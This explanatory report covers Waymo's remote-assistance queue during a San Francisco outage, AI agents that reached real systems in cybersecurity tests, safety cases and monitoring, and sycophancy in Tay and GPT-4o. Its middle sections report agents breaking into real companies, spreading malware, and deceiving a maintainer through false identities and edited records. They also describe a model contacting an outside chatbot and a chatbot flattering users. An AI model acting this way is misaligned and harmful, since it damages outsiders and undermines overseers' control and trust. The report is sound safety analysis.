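If every alarm goes to a remote agent, the agents spend nearly all their time on scenes where nothing is wrong. They may come to expect false alarms, as nurses do after many false sepsis alerts. There is no evidence that this happened in Austin, but the possibility is a reason to test the agents' accuracy on rare dangerous cases separately from their average accuracy. The alarms also take up the agents' time, which matters most when many cars need help at once.

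### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to almost a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that a car may also ask a remote agent to confirm that it can go. The company introduced these checks when its fleet was much smaller, and says they worked during smaller outages. That Saturday its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections, but requests came in faster than agents could answer them. Some cars waited at intersections and added to the congestion.

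Waymo (2026) gave more detail to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services in the state. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area. Waymo says its cars had no notable trouble with dark signals in the first hours. At about 5 p.m., the requests rose well above normal, and at 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended service. It recorded 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer in which a car could not proceed without outside help. In over 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. Waymo points out that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic jams.

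According to the city's record, the trouble started earlier and lasted longer. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 incidents with automated vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. At 2:20 p.m., the first firefighters to reach the substation found a Waymo car blocking traffic and had to move it before other units could get through. Another stalled car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency crews 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. Most reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service.

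Stopping and asking for help is a reasonable fallback for a single car, because an agent is usually free to answer. For example, 20 agents who each take one minute per request can handle 1,200 requests an hour. If the company has 800 cars, and each asks for help once every two hours on a normal day, the agents get 400 requests an hour and few cars wait long. A power cut, however, makes many cars ask at the same time.

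Now suppose a power cut makes each moving car ask three times an hour. If all 800 cars kept moving, they would send 2,400 requests an hour, twice what the agents can handle. Cars therefore queue until only 400 are moving, because those 400 send exactly 1,200 requests an hour. The other 400 stand still, and each request takes

400 / 1,200 hours = 20 minutes.

Half the fleet is blocking the road, even though the software drives as well as on a normal day and every agent may answer correctly. In a test with one car, an agent would have answered after about a minute. Waymo's real figures are not public. According to The Voice of San Francisco, the company told a city hearing in March 2026 that it had about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that Waymo declined to disclose the ratio of remote staff to cars.

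Extra agents would not have solved the whole problem. The outage also disrupted mobile phone networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), and a car without a connection cannot reach an agent. The hotline that emergency crews used to get help also had long delays during the outage. In Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*, Philip Koopman, a specialist in automated vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, calls the event an apparent "operational management failure".

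Only the scale of the situation was new, although Waymo called it a novel challenge. The company had already designed its cars for dark traffic lights and had been through smaller outages. San Francisco reports that on June 8, 2025, its dispatchers called the hotline five times and got no effective response until the mayor sent a text message. A company that had calculated how many cars could need help at once might have predicted the queue without knowing what would cause it.

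Since the outage, Waymo has added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic signals, and it can now mark an area as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests. In the example above, halving the requests would get the whole fleet moving again. However, each car then relies more on its own judgment at intersections where Waymo used to want that judgment checked. San Francisco wants regulators to require emergency plans that scale with fleet size, and exercises to test them.

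### Waymo's crash rate compared with human drivers'

Despite these failures, Waymo has a good crash record. In the main peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (*Traffic Injury Prevention*, 2025), Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues examined 56.7 million miles that Waymo cars had driven without a human at the wheel. They sorted the crashes into eleven types and compared Waymo's rates with human rates, which they calculated from police-reported crashes and state data on miles driven.

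Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out*. Human Progress lists reductions of 96% in injury crashes at intersections, 92% in crashes with pedestrians and 82% in crashes with cyclists.

Kusano and colleagues worked for Waymo, so the study was not independent, although it was peer-reviewed. Outsiders can check part of the evidence because companies must report crashes of automated vehicles to NHTSA. NPR notes that separate analyses by the technology site Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI supported Waymo's claim to be safer than human drivers.

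Waymo's later figures cover much more driving but are not peer-reviewed. Its public dashboard lists 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, including 21.1 million in Austin and 8.6 million in Atlanta. Pulse 2.0's *Waymo* reports that, at 170 million miles, the company's results included 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than human drivers would have had. The peer-reviewed study appeared online in May 2025, so it cannot cover the software that Waymo released that August.

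### Whether a low crash rate makes up for the violations

External safety includes more than a crash rate measures, since a crash rate counts only collisions. A car that illegally passes a stopped school bus exposes children to danger even if it hits no one, and a patient can be harmed if an ambulance arrives 40 minutes late.

Waymo's statement that no collision occurred is also weak evidence that the risk was low. Austin and Atlanta had together reported 25 violations by the time of the recall. If each had an 11% chance of ending in a collision, there would still be about a 5% chance of 25 passes without one. The absence of collisions therefore rules out only a very high risk. Waymo adds that the cars' sensors were working normally as they passed the buses, so a car could still have braked for a child it detected. This lowers the risk, but a child who steps out from in front of a bus may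 be hidden until the last moment.

On January 23, 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV near an elementary school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries (NHTSA, 2026). No school bus was involved, and a human driver might have hit the child at a higher speed. But the crash illustrates why drivers must stop for a school bus even when they can't see anyone crossing. A child may be hidden from both people and sensors until it is too late to stop.

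The best argument for keeping the cars on the road is that human drivers would replace them. On East Oltorf Street, five of the six vehicles that passed the bus were not Waymo's. If Waymo had stopped operating during school hours, some of its passengers would have traveled with human drivers, who on the available evidence crash more often and also pass school buses. Waymo's board looked at how often people pass stopped school buses before it decided on the recall. If the company published that comparison, outsiders could judge whether its cars are better around buses. The overall crash rate doesn't show this, since a car can be much safer than a human at intersections and worse around stopped school buses.

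A faulty release gives every car in the fleet the same weakness, but a correction reaches them just as fast, which is an advantage over retraining thousands of human drivers. This advantage depends on finding the right cause, and violations that continue after a fix suggest that the company has found only part of the cause.

A company can restrict where and when its cars drive until it has found the rest. Waymo has done this for other hazards. In 2026, it tightened its weather limits while it worked on a permanent fix for software that had allowed cars to drive into standing water on faster roads (NHTSA, 2026). It also restricted freeway driving because cars could enter closed construction zones, according to another NHTSA recall. Albeu's *SHBA-ja heton Waymo-n pasi robotaksitë dyshohet se nuk ndalojnë pranë autobusëve shkollorë* (2026) reports that California's motor vehicle department then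 barred Waymo from the state's freeways in November. Around school buses, the company relied on its update instead. A narrower restriction than the one Austin requested, such as keeping empty cars off bus routes at pickup times, would have had little effect on passengers, and the car that passed the bus on January 12 was empty.

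## AI agents that reached real systems during tests

A robotaxi company can limit where and when its cars drive. Such limits are harder to set for an AI agent, a language model that uses tools such as a web browser or a command line to pursue a goal over many steps with little human help. At each step, the model receives the goal and a record of what has happened so far, then chooses an action. Software carries out the action and adds the result to the record. The cycle repeats until the task ends or somebody stops it.

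### Why nobody can list an agent's situations

If an agent can choose among 20 actions at each step, there are 20^100, or about 10^130, possible sequences of 100 steps. A car also meets more situations than anyone can list, but most of them come from the road, while an agent creates many of its own. If an agent opens an account under a false name, someone may later question that name, and a tester who did not expect the false name would not have tested that conversation.

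Long tasks also give rare mistakes more chances to occur. If an agent has a probability *q* of doing something harmful at each step, and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one harmful action in *n* steps is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*.

If an agent has a one in 10,000 chance of failing at each step, independently of the other steps, its chance of failing at least once is 0.1% in a task of 10 steps and 39% in a task of 5,000. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, describes a model trained for long tasks. When OpenAI staff began limited use of the model, it failed in ways that the company's earlier tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and added monitoring that follows a whole task. It then restored limited access.

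### Tests with an unnoticed internet connection

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of an isolated environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, then searched the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six runs Claude had gained unauthorized access to the real systems of three organizations.

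All six runs were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a tester hides a piece of secret information, the flag, on another computer and the model has to break in and retrieve it. Developers use these exercises to measure how much a model could help an attacker. Irregular, an outside company, provided the environments. Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that it was in a simulation without internet access, but set no limits on where it could look for the flag. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the machines had internet access without either company knowing.

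The three models involved responded differently to signs that their targets were real.

| Model | Who was affected | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 (four runs) | A company whose web address matched the fictional target's name; Claude obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of its data | Identified the company as real in all four runs, and continued |
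| Mythos 5 (one run) | 15 systems that ran malicious software it had published, including one at a security company, whose credentials it took | Considered the possibility, then concluded that it was in a simulation |
| Internal research model (one run) | A company whose web application it broke into | Concluded that the target was real, and stopped |

Anthropic halted all its cybersecurity tests on July 23, the day it began the review. When it contacted the organizations four days later, the two it could reach had not noticed the intrusions. It has since promised to monitor test records continuously and check its vendors more rigorously. It was also discussing an outside review with METR, which evaluates AI models. Anthropic thinks Claude would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompt had clearly defined which systems were off limits.

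Meta confirmed a similar incident on August 5. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Gold, 2026) reports that a configuration mistake by Irregular gave Meta's Muse Spark model internet access, and the model broke into another company's systems. The Straits Times' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* cites a report that the model also altered those systems. Neither Meta nor the report named the company. Irregular said the same problem had caused Anthropic's incident and that it was writing guidance on containing such tests. Meta said it was investigating and would publish a full account.

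### The British tests with open internet access

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately connected its agents to the internet. It wanted to measure what the models could do with a human attacker's resources, and the agents needed to download tools. For the same reason, it disabled the developers' cyber classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous requests and actions. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve a challenge on simulated networks. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unauthorized actions against real people or organizations. AISI counted 19 such actions, all between July 25 and 28, 2026.

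In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It created false identities and used them to press a volunteer maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. Agents also sent harmful files to real people. One left public messages offering to cooperate with other agents, and it also left accounts that later agents found and used.

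On July 28, AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving the institute's systems. Staff stopped all runs within about an hour and have found no evidence of real-world harm. Scientific American reports that the institute considered the attempt on the software project its clearest example so far of an agent persistently trying to deceive a real person without specific instructions to do so.

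AISI now plans to restrict internet access on its simulated networks, monitor tests while they run, and check that each task has a solution within the rules. It is also auditing earlier tests for similar behavior.

### What the 8 percent measures

The ten runs were 8.2% of the 122, but the models differed widely. The two actions by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol came from a single run, so the other nine runs must have been Mythos 5's.

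| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8.2% |

The overall share therefore depends on how often AISI ran each model. If all 122 runs had used Mythos 5, and it had behaved the same way, about 26 would have included unsanctioned actions. The runs also affected one another, because later agents used accounts that an earlier one had left behind. The usual formulas for sampling error assume independent runs, so they would make the result look more precise than it is.

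Even a precise figure would not give the rate in ordinary use. Let *c* stand for a set of conditions, *P*(*c*) for how often they occur in use, and *r*(*c*) for the share of tasks with unsanctioned actions under them. Then

rate in ordinary use = sum over all *c* of *P*(*c*) × *r*(*c*).

AISI measured *r* under one unusual set of conditions: a difficult hacking task, open internet access and no classifiers. Suppose a company's agents perform a million tasks a day. If one task in 100,000 resembles AISI's test, a rate of 8.2% would mean about 0.8 such events a day from those tasks. If only one in ten million does, it would mean about one event every four months. The test did not measure how common such tasks are, or *r* under any other conditions.

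In Anthropic's review, Claude entered real systems in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. This rate and AISI's differ by a factor of about 1,900, which shows how much the test conditions matter, although AISI also counted unsuccessful attempts. Both rates come from models without the full protections of the products on sale. Anthropic says those protections would have blocked what Claude did in its tests.

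### Misreading, disobedience and weak supervision

Anthropic describes its incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software around a model, and alignment is how well the model's behavior matches what people intend. On this reading, Claude did the task it was given and treated real systems as part of the exercise because its prompt contained a false statement.

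The run with Mythos 5 fits this account best. Early on, the model wrote in its reasoning that publishing the malicious software on the real internet would be an attack and not acceptable. It then concluded that the internet was simulated, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year 2026, which was correct. A model trained mostly on data from earlier years may treat the actual date as a sign that a situation is staged, which would be a distribution shift between its training and the present.

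The false statement does not excuse everything the model did during the run. Holding back in an exercise would have lost it only a point, while putting malicious software on strangers' computers can do serious damage. The model should have stopped if there was even a small chance that it was on the real internet. Anthropic also criticizes the model's conduct, regardless of what the model concluded about its surroundings, and plans more training on this point.

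Opus 4.7's behavior is harder to excuse because it continued after identifying the company as real. In two of its four runs, it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise. It did not disobey an explicit instruction, since the prompt described the environment as offline but never prohibited attacks on outsiders. But Bloomfield and Rushby's definition of failure includes departures from what people implicitly expect, and people would expect a human tester who discovered that the target was a real business to stop and ask.

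AISI's case gives less support to the explanation that the agents honestly mistook real systems for part of an exercise. The institute had deliberately connected the agents to the internet, and Mythos 5 disguised its activity when a person challenged it. But an agent might also do this if it believed the challenge was part of the exercise, and AISI says the evidence about what the agents understood is mixed. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt made the task appear impossible within the rules, while in others the agent could have solved the task as intended and still went beyond it. AISI had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people or to use the internet only for downloading tools, because it had not thought models with alignment training needed such instructions.

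Outside critics mostly blame the organizations. Simon Willison, a software developer, was not surprised that agents attacked real targets, since AISI had given them internet access and switched off the classifiers. McKerchar's *When AI doesn't know the target is real* treats the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic as containment failures that familiar security practices address. Gordon Rios of the company Magnitude told SC Media that the AI industry has spent far less time checking what its models can reach than making them more powerful.

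Their criticism is well founded. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular had properly checked whether the test machines were offline. AISI concedes that it judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. It ran its agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment that kept them away from its other systems, and none tried to break out. But systems elsewhere on the internet had only their own defenses and the agents' conduct to protect them.

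But weak containment does not explain why the models behaved so differently. Five models completed 44 of AISI's runs without an unsanctioned action, while Mythos 5 took such actions in about one run in five. The five models may have been less capable or just lucky, so this does not prove they were better aligned. Anthropic's most encouraging finding is that its newest model stopped by itself, but this comes from a single run, and the model had already scanned about 9,000 targets and broken into one. Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from three incidents.

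Researchers often worry that a model will recognize a test and behave better than it would in real use, which makes test results misleadingly good. In Anthropic's tests, agents instead mistook real systems for part of a test, which removed a reason for restraint. To learn how a model acts when the stakes are real, a developer therefore has to know what situation the model thinks it is in. The written reasoning of Mythos 5 shows how easily that can change within one run.

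### Safety cases for frontier AI

A safety case would have made these organizations write down their assumptions. It is the kind of structured argument that UL 4600 covers for automated vehicles. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed using safety cases for the most capable AI models, to help developers explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

For a hacking test, the main claim might be that the agent will not harm anyone outside the test. One smaller claim is that the agent cannot reach the internet, and a check of every connection would provide evidence for it. Another is that someone will notice and stop the agent if it gets out, and the evidence would come from a drill. A statement in the prompt that there is no internet access is not evidence for either claim.

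The argument also has to show that the protections do not fail together. Suppose an agent accidentally gets online in one run in 100, and a monitor misses one such event in 20. If the two failures are independent, an agent gets online unnoticed in one run in 2,000. But if staff monitor only the runs they think are online, they miss every accidental connection, and the rate is one in 100.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains why safety cases are harder to write for AI than for aircraft or nuclear plants. Engineers design those systems to a specification, whereas developers discover many of an AI model's abilities only after training it. There is often no agreed correct answer to test against, and a company that builds on someone else's model may not control when that model changes. Anthropic has published sketches of safety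 cases and notes that a full one could run to hundreds of pages. Ideally, a safety case would end with an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe, but nobody can yet calculate one convincingly from tests of behavior alone.

### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

On September 20, 2026, an OpenAI model in training used a gap in the network settings to contact an outside chatbot. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. During the stop, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before developers continue any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model is rewarded for successful attempts at tasks. OpenAI wants the documentation to develop into full safety cases, but calls this an "aspirational north star" and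 doubts that AI can soon match the rigor of aviation or nuclear power.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the safeguards the documentation should cover. Developers would remove training tasks that reward cheating and penalize models that exploit their test environments. They would have models from the training run attack the sandbox to find its gaps, and would keep tamper-proof records of the agents' actions. A live monitor would alert a person on call and could pause the run. The automated graders would not see the model's step-by-step reasoning, so that training would not teach the model to hide its intentions from the monitors that read that reasoning.

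According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers would review each safety case, and any one of them could veto the training run. The managers in charge of training would also answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledged an urgent alert in time, the run would pause automatically. Pausing a training run does not block ambulances, so it avoids one weakness of Waymo's fallback during the San Francisco power cut.

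The guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not the use of models inside or outside the company. The incidents at Anthropic, Meta and AISI happened in capability tests, so a rule limited to training runs would not have required a safety case for them. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that the full proposal would greatly improve on current practice but might not be enough. The reviewers would also be OpenAI executives, who have a commercial interest in continuing.

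### Developments since October 2026

OpenAI resumed training on October 1 with its models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. Every research task in which a model acts as an agent now needs an approved safety case. A central system called Control Room can stop a task within 35 seconds of the decision to intervene. If Control Room fails, it blocks all requests to the models it covers until it works again.

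OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026) extends the approach beyond training. A model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to employee use, and another before public release. The company also has its strongest models repeatedly try to escape from the research environment. These tests are better evidence of containment than an untested assumption, but, as with the attacks on KataGo, one model's failure to escape does not prove that a more capable model would fail too.

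On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors who now check part of the argument: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but argues that they give less than the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. Apollo may publish unfavorable findings, although OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential evidence.

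Apollo will examine four claims: that training did not reward models for working against their developers, that demanding tests do not provoke such behavior, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it. The third claim depends heavily on the fourth, because finding no attempts is weak evidence if monitors would have missed them.

By December 1, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had proposed that all developers demonstrate adequate safeguards before their models pass agreed levels of capability. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that they want to set these levels partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and do not reflect gains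 from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become a much more capable agent without passing a level that requires a new safety case. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the levels.

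## Chatbots changed by their users' feedback: Tay and GPT-4o

Users show developers which chatbot answers they like by rating them, replying to them or returning to the chatbot. A developer can use this information to improve a chatbot, but people also like some answers that are false or bad for them. Researchers call a chatbot's tendency to agree with its users or flatter them too much "sycophancy". Two well-known chatbots got worse because of their users. In 2016, people deliberately provoked Microsoft's Tay into posting racist messages. In 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4o began to flatter people, probably in part because OpenAI had trained it on ratings from ordinary users who meant no harm.

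### Tay's sixteen hours on Twitter

Microsoft released Tay on Twitter on March 23, 2016, with the personality of a 19-year-old American. The company built the chatbot from anonymized public data and text by professional comedians, according to New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm*. Fortune (2016) quotes Microsoft's promise: "The more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets." MIT Technology Review's *Why Microsoft Accidentally Unleashed a Neo-Nazi Sexbot* (2016) reports that Tay gained more than 50,000 followers and sent over 96,000 tweets. Some of the tweets praised Hitler or denied the Holocaust, and Microsoft took Tay offline within 16 hours.

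Many of Tay's worst tweets were copies of what users had told it to repeat. flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me* argues that this "repeat after me" feature, rather than bad learning, explains nearly everything that went wrong. But Tay also produced offensive answers that nobody had dictated. When a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay replied that Gervais had learned totalitarianism from Hitler.

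Microsoft first said that some of Tay's responses were inappropriate "as it learns", according to Fortune. The company then blamed a coordinated effort to abuse Tay's "commenting skills", as quoted in Spokane Public Radio's *Microsoft Chatbot Snafu Shows Our Robot Overlords Aren't Ready Yet* (2016). Microsoft apologized for the tweets two days after the launch, in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016).

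Microsoft has not made public how Tay learned. Users' messages may have changed its weights or its stored text, or Tay may have just repeated them, which would not be learning. The difference affects the repair, because a developer can remove a repeat command in minutes but may have to retrain a model if abusive messages have changed its weights.

Microsoft had some reason for confidence, since its similar chatbot Xiaoice had talked with millions of people in China without a major incident. But Tay's users behaved differently, a distribution shift that Microsoft could have foreseen. Santa Clara University's *A Tale of Two Chatbots* reports that other chatbot designers criticized Microsoft for failing to anticipate the abuse.

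### What OpenAI changed in GPT-4o

GPT-4o was the model behind ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users in April 2025. OpenAI retrained the model from time to time and sent the new version to everyone, rather than having it learn from each conversation as it happened. OpenAI had released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness since May 2024.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company makes such an update. It first trains the model on examples of ideal answers. It then uses reinforcement learning, scoring the model's answers with several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. OpenAI tests many small changes to this process separately, combines them into one model and evaluates the result.

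The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably made the problem worse. ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations also contributed in some cases, although OpenAI had no evidence that memory increases sycophancy in general.

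The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy. So the written specification was sound on this point, unlike the heating program's, but the reward used to train the model did not match it.

### Why OpenAI released the update

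Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of prompts. These covered mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness, and the results looked good. The safety evaluations that could block a release mostly concerned harm by malicious users. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, though OpenAI researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance.

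OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which it gave the new model to a small number of users and compared their ratings and usage with those of other users. The users who received the new model seemed to like it. But the test relied partly on user ratings, as the new reward did. If training had taught the model to get thumbs-up ratings by flattering people, the test would have made the flattery look like an improvement.

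In the remaining, more independent check, experienced staff talked with the model to judge whether it behaved well, and some said it "felt" slightly off. They did not identify sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI had to choose between these impressions and the good test results, and released the update because users in the trial had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision.

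The release began on Thursday, April 24, and reached all users the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from user feedback and internal monitoring that something was wrong. That night, to reduce the flattery, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on April 29, said mainly that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* calls that explanation "paper thin". OpenAI's more detailed account of May 2 added the reward signal, the A/B test and the testers' doubts. Neither OpenAI account gives the weight of the ratings in the reward or compares versions trained with and without them, so outsiders cannot check how much of the flattery the ratings caused.

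### How a reward for approval can favor flattery

Suppose a user plans to put all their savings into a friend's restaurant and asks a chatbot for its opinion. A candid answer explains the risk, and a flattering one praises the user's courage. The main reward signal gives the candid answer 0.8 and the flattering answer 0.6. Users would give a thumbs-up to the candid answer 50% of the time and to the flattering one 90% of the time. If *w* is the weight of user approval, the total reward is

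(1 − *w*) × main reward + *w* × approval.

| | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Main reward | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Approval | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Total with *w* = 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Total with *w* = 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.72 |

The ranking reverses when *w* exceeds one third, even if nobody decides that flattery is good. The main signal still gives candor a higher score, but it has less weight.

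Training can then turn a small difference in reward into a large change in behavior. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyze the standard method of training on human feedback, which rewards good answers but penalizes the model for moving too far from its original behavior. In the ideal case, training multiplies the original probability of each answer by

e^(*βr*),

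where *r* is the reward and *β* is the strength of the training, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

Suppose the model originally gave the flattering answer 30% of the time. With *w* = 0.4, the flattering answer's advantage is only 0.04. After training, the model gives it 39% of the time when *β* = 10 and 76% of the time when *β* = 50. With *w* = 0.2, the same training would reduce flattery to 16% when *β* = 10 and to less than 1% when *β* = 50. Stronger training makes the model better or worse depending on which answer has the higher reward.

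The developer can get the same effect without changing the weights. The original model can write four answers, and the system can send the user the one with the highest reward. The user then receives flattery whenever any of the four is flattering. With *w* = 0.4, this happens 76% of the time.

Real models can give many different answers to a question. Shapira and colleagues prove that under weak training, sycophancy increases if answers that agree with a user's false belief have a higher average reward than answers that correct it. Under strong training, a few agreeable answers with very high rewards can increase sycophancy even if corrections have the higher average reward. A model that almost always corrects a given mistake changes little, because training has few agreeable answers to amplify. In their experiments, rewards often favored agreement, and this changed the model's behavior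 in every configuration they considered.

They propose subtracting a penalty from the reward for agreement, just large enough to keep sycophancy from rising above its original level. In the restaurant example, a penalty of 0.04 would keep flattery at 30%. But the penalty would not remove that existing flattery, and the developer would need a reliable way to detect flattery.

*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) is more pessimistic. It argues that a choice between two answers records too little of what a person values, so no amount of preference data can separate better answers from more agreeable ones. It considers negative feedback a more reliable signal. OpenAI also found thumbs-down ratings informative, because they usually mean that something went wrong. But users can give a thumbs-down to a correct answer that they dislike, and training on that rating would directly discourage candor.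 Work by Shapira and colleagues suggests that the problem is at least partly fixable, since the direction of the change depends on the reward, which a developer can correct.

### How often chatbots side with the user

The most detailed study of these effects is *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026). Cheng, Lee and colleagues first tested 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other developers on 11,587 prompts. On average, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

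The prompts included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the poster in 51% of them. Another 6,560 prompts described potentially harmful actions, such as lying about when a document was sent or forging a signature, and the models endorsed the action in 47% of cases.

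That rate leaves out answers without an explicit position. For the median model, only 1,432 answers to the 6,560 statements explicitly approved or disapproved, so a 47% rate means about one answer in ten endorsed the action outright. Most of the others were neutral or gave help without comment. When Cheng, Lee and colleagues counted these answers in other ways in their 2025 preprint, the models still endorsed actions much more often than people did.

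The GPT-4o version tested in the preprint dates from November 2024, before the April update, so withdrawing that update could not have removed all of ChatGPT's sycophancy. The tests ended in August 2025 and do not cover newer models.

### What flattery does to users

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined they had written a Reddit post, then read an answer that either took their side or agreed with the forum that they were wrong. In the third, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives for eight rounds with one of two versions of GPT-4o, assigned at random. The researchers instructed one version to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and morally unacceptable.

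Afterwards, participants rated how right they had been and how willing they were to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. The table compares people who received flattering answers with those who received critical ones.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, friendly or neutral tone | 804 | +62% | −28% |
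| Imagined conflict, adviser labeled human or AI | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +25% | −10% |

Neither a friendly tone nor the label changed these effects significantly. Participants trusted advice less when they thought it came from an AI, but it influenced their judgment just as much. Telling people that an answer comes from a machine is therefore unlikely to protect them from flattery.

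The experiments had no neutral chatbot for comparison, so part of each difference may come from the critical version making people less sure of themselves. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that people often took neutral answers as approval. The experiments also measured intentions immediately after one reading or conversation, so they don't show whether anyone later failed to apologize or what happens after months of use.

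Participants rated the flattering answers 9% to 15% higher in quality. In the live chat, they also trusted the flattering chatbot more and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. A developer who used these ratings as a reward would train the chatbot to give the answers that made people less willing to repair their relationships.

### Why approval is a poor measure of external safety

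A user usually rates an answer within seconds, before anyone can know whether the advice was good. The person who takes the restaurant advice gives it a thumbs-up that day but may lose their savings a year later. After withdrawing the update, OpenAI said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction, which would catch some of these cases.

User ratings don't measure how a chatbot affects other people, even if every user is satisfied. When someone asks a chatbot about a quarrel, only that user can rate the answer. Cheng and colleagues found that the flattering answers were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. If the user never apologizes, the other person is harmed too.

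Averages also hide rare and serious harm. Suppose flattery seriously harms one user in 100,000 each week. That would be 5,000 people a week among 500 million users, but a one-week trial with 10,000 users would have only about a 10% chance of including anyone harmed. Even if it did include someone, that person might have liked the answers.

### What is known about vulnerable users

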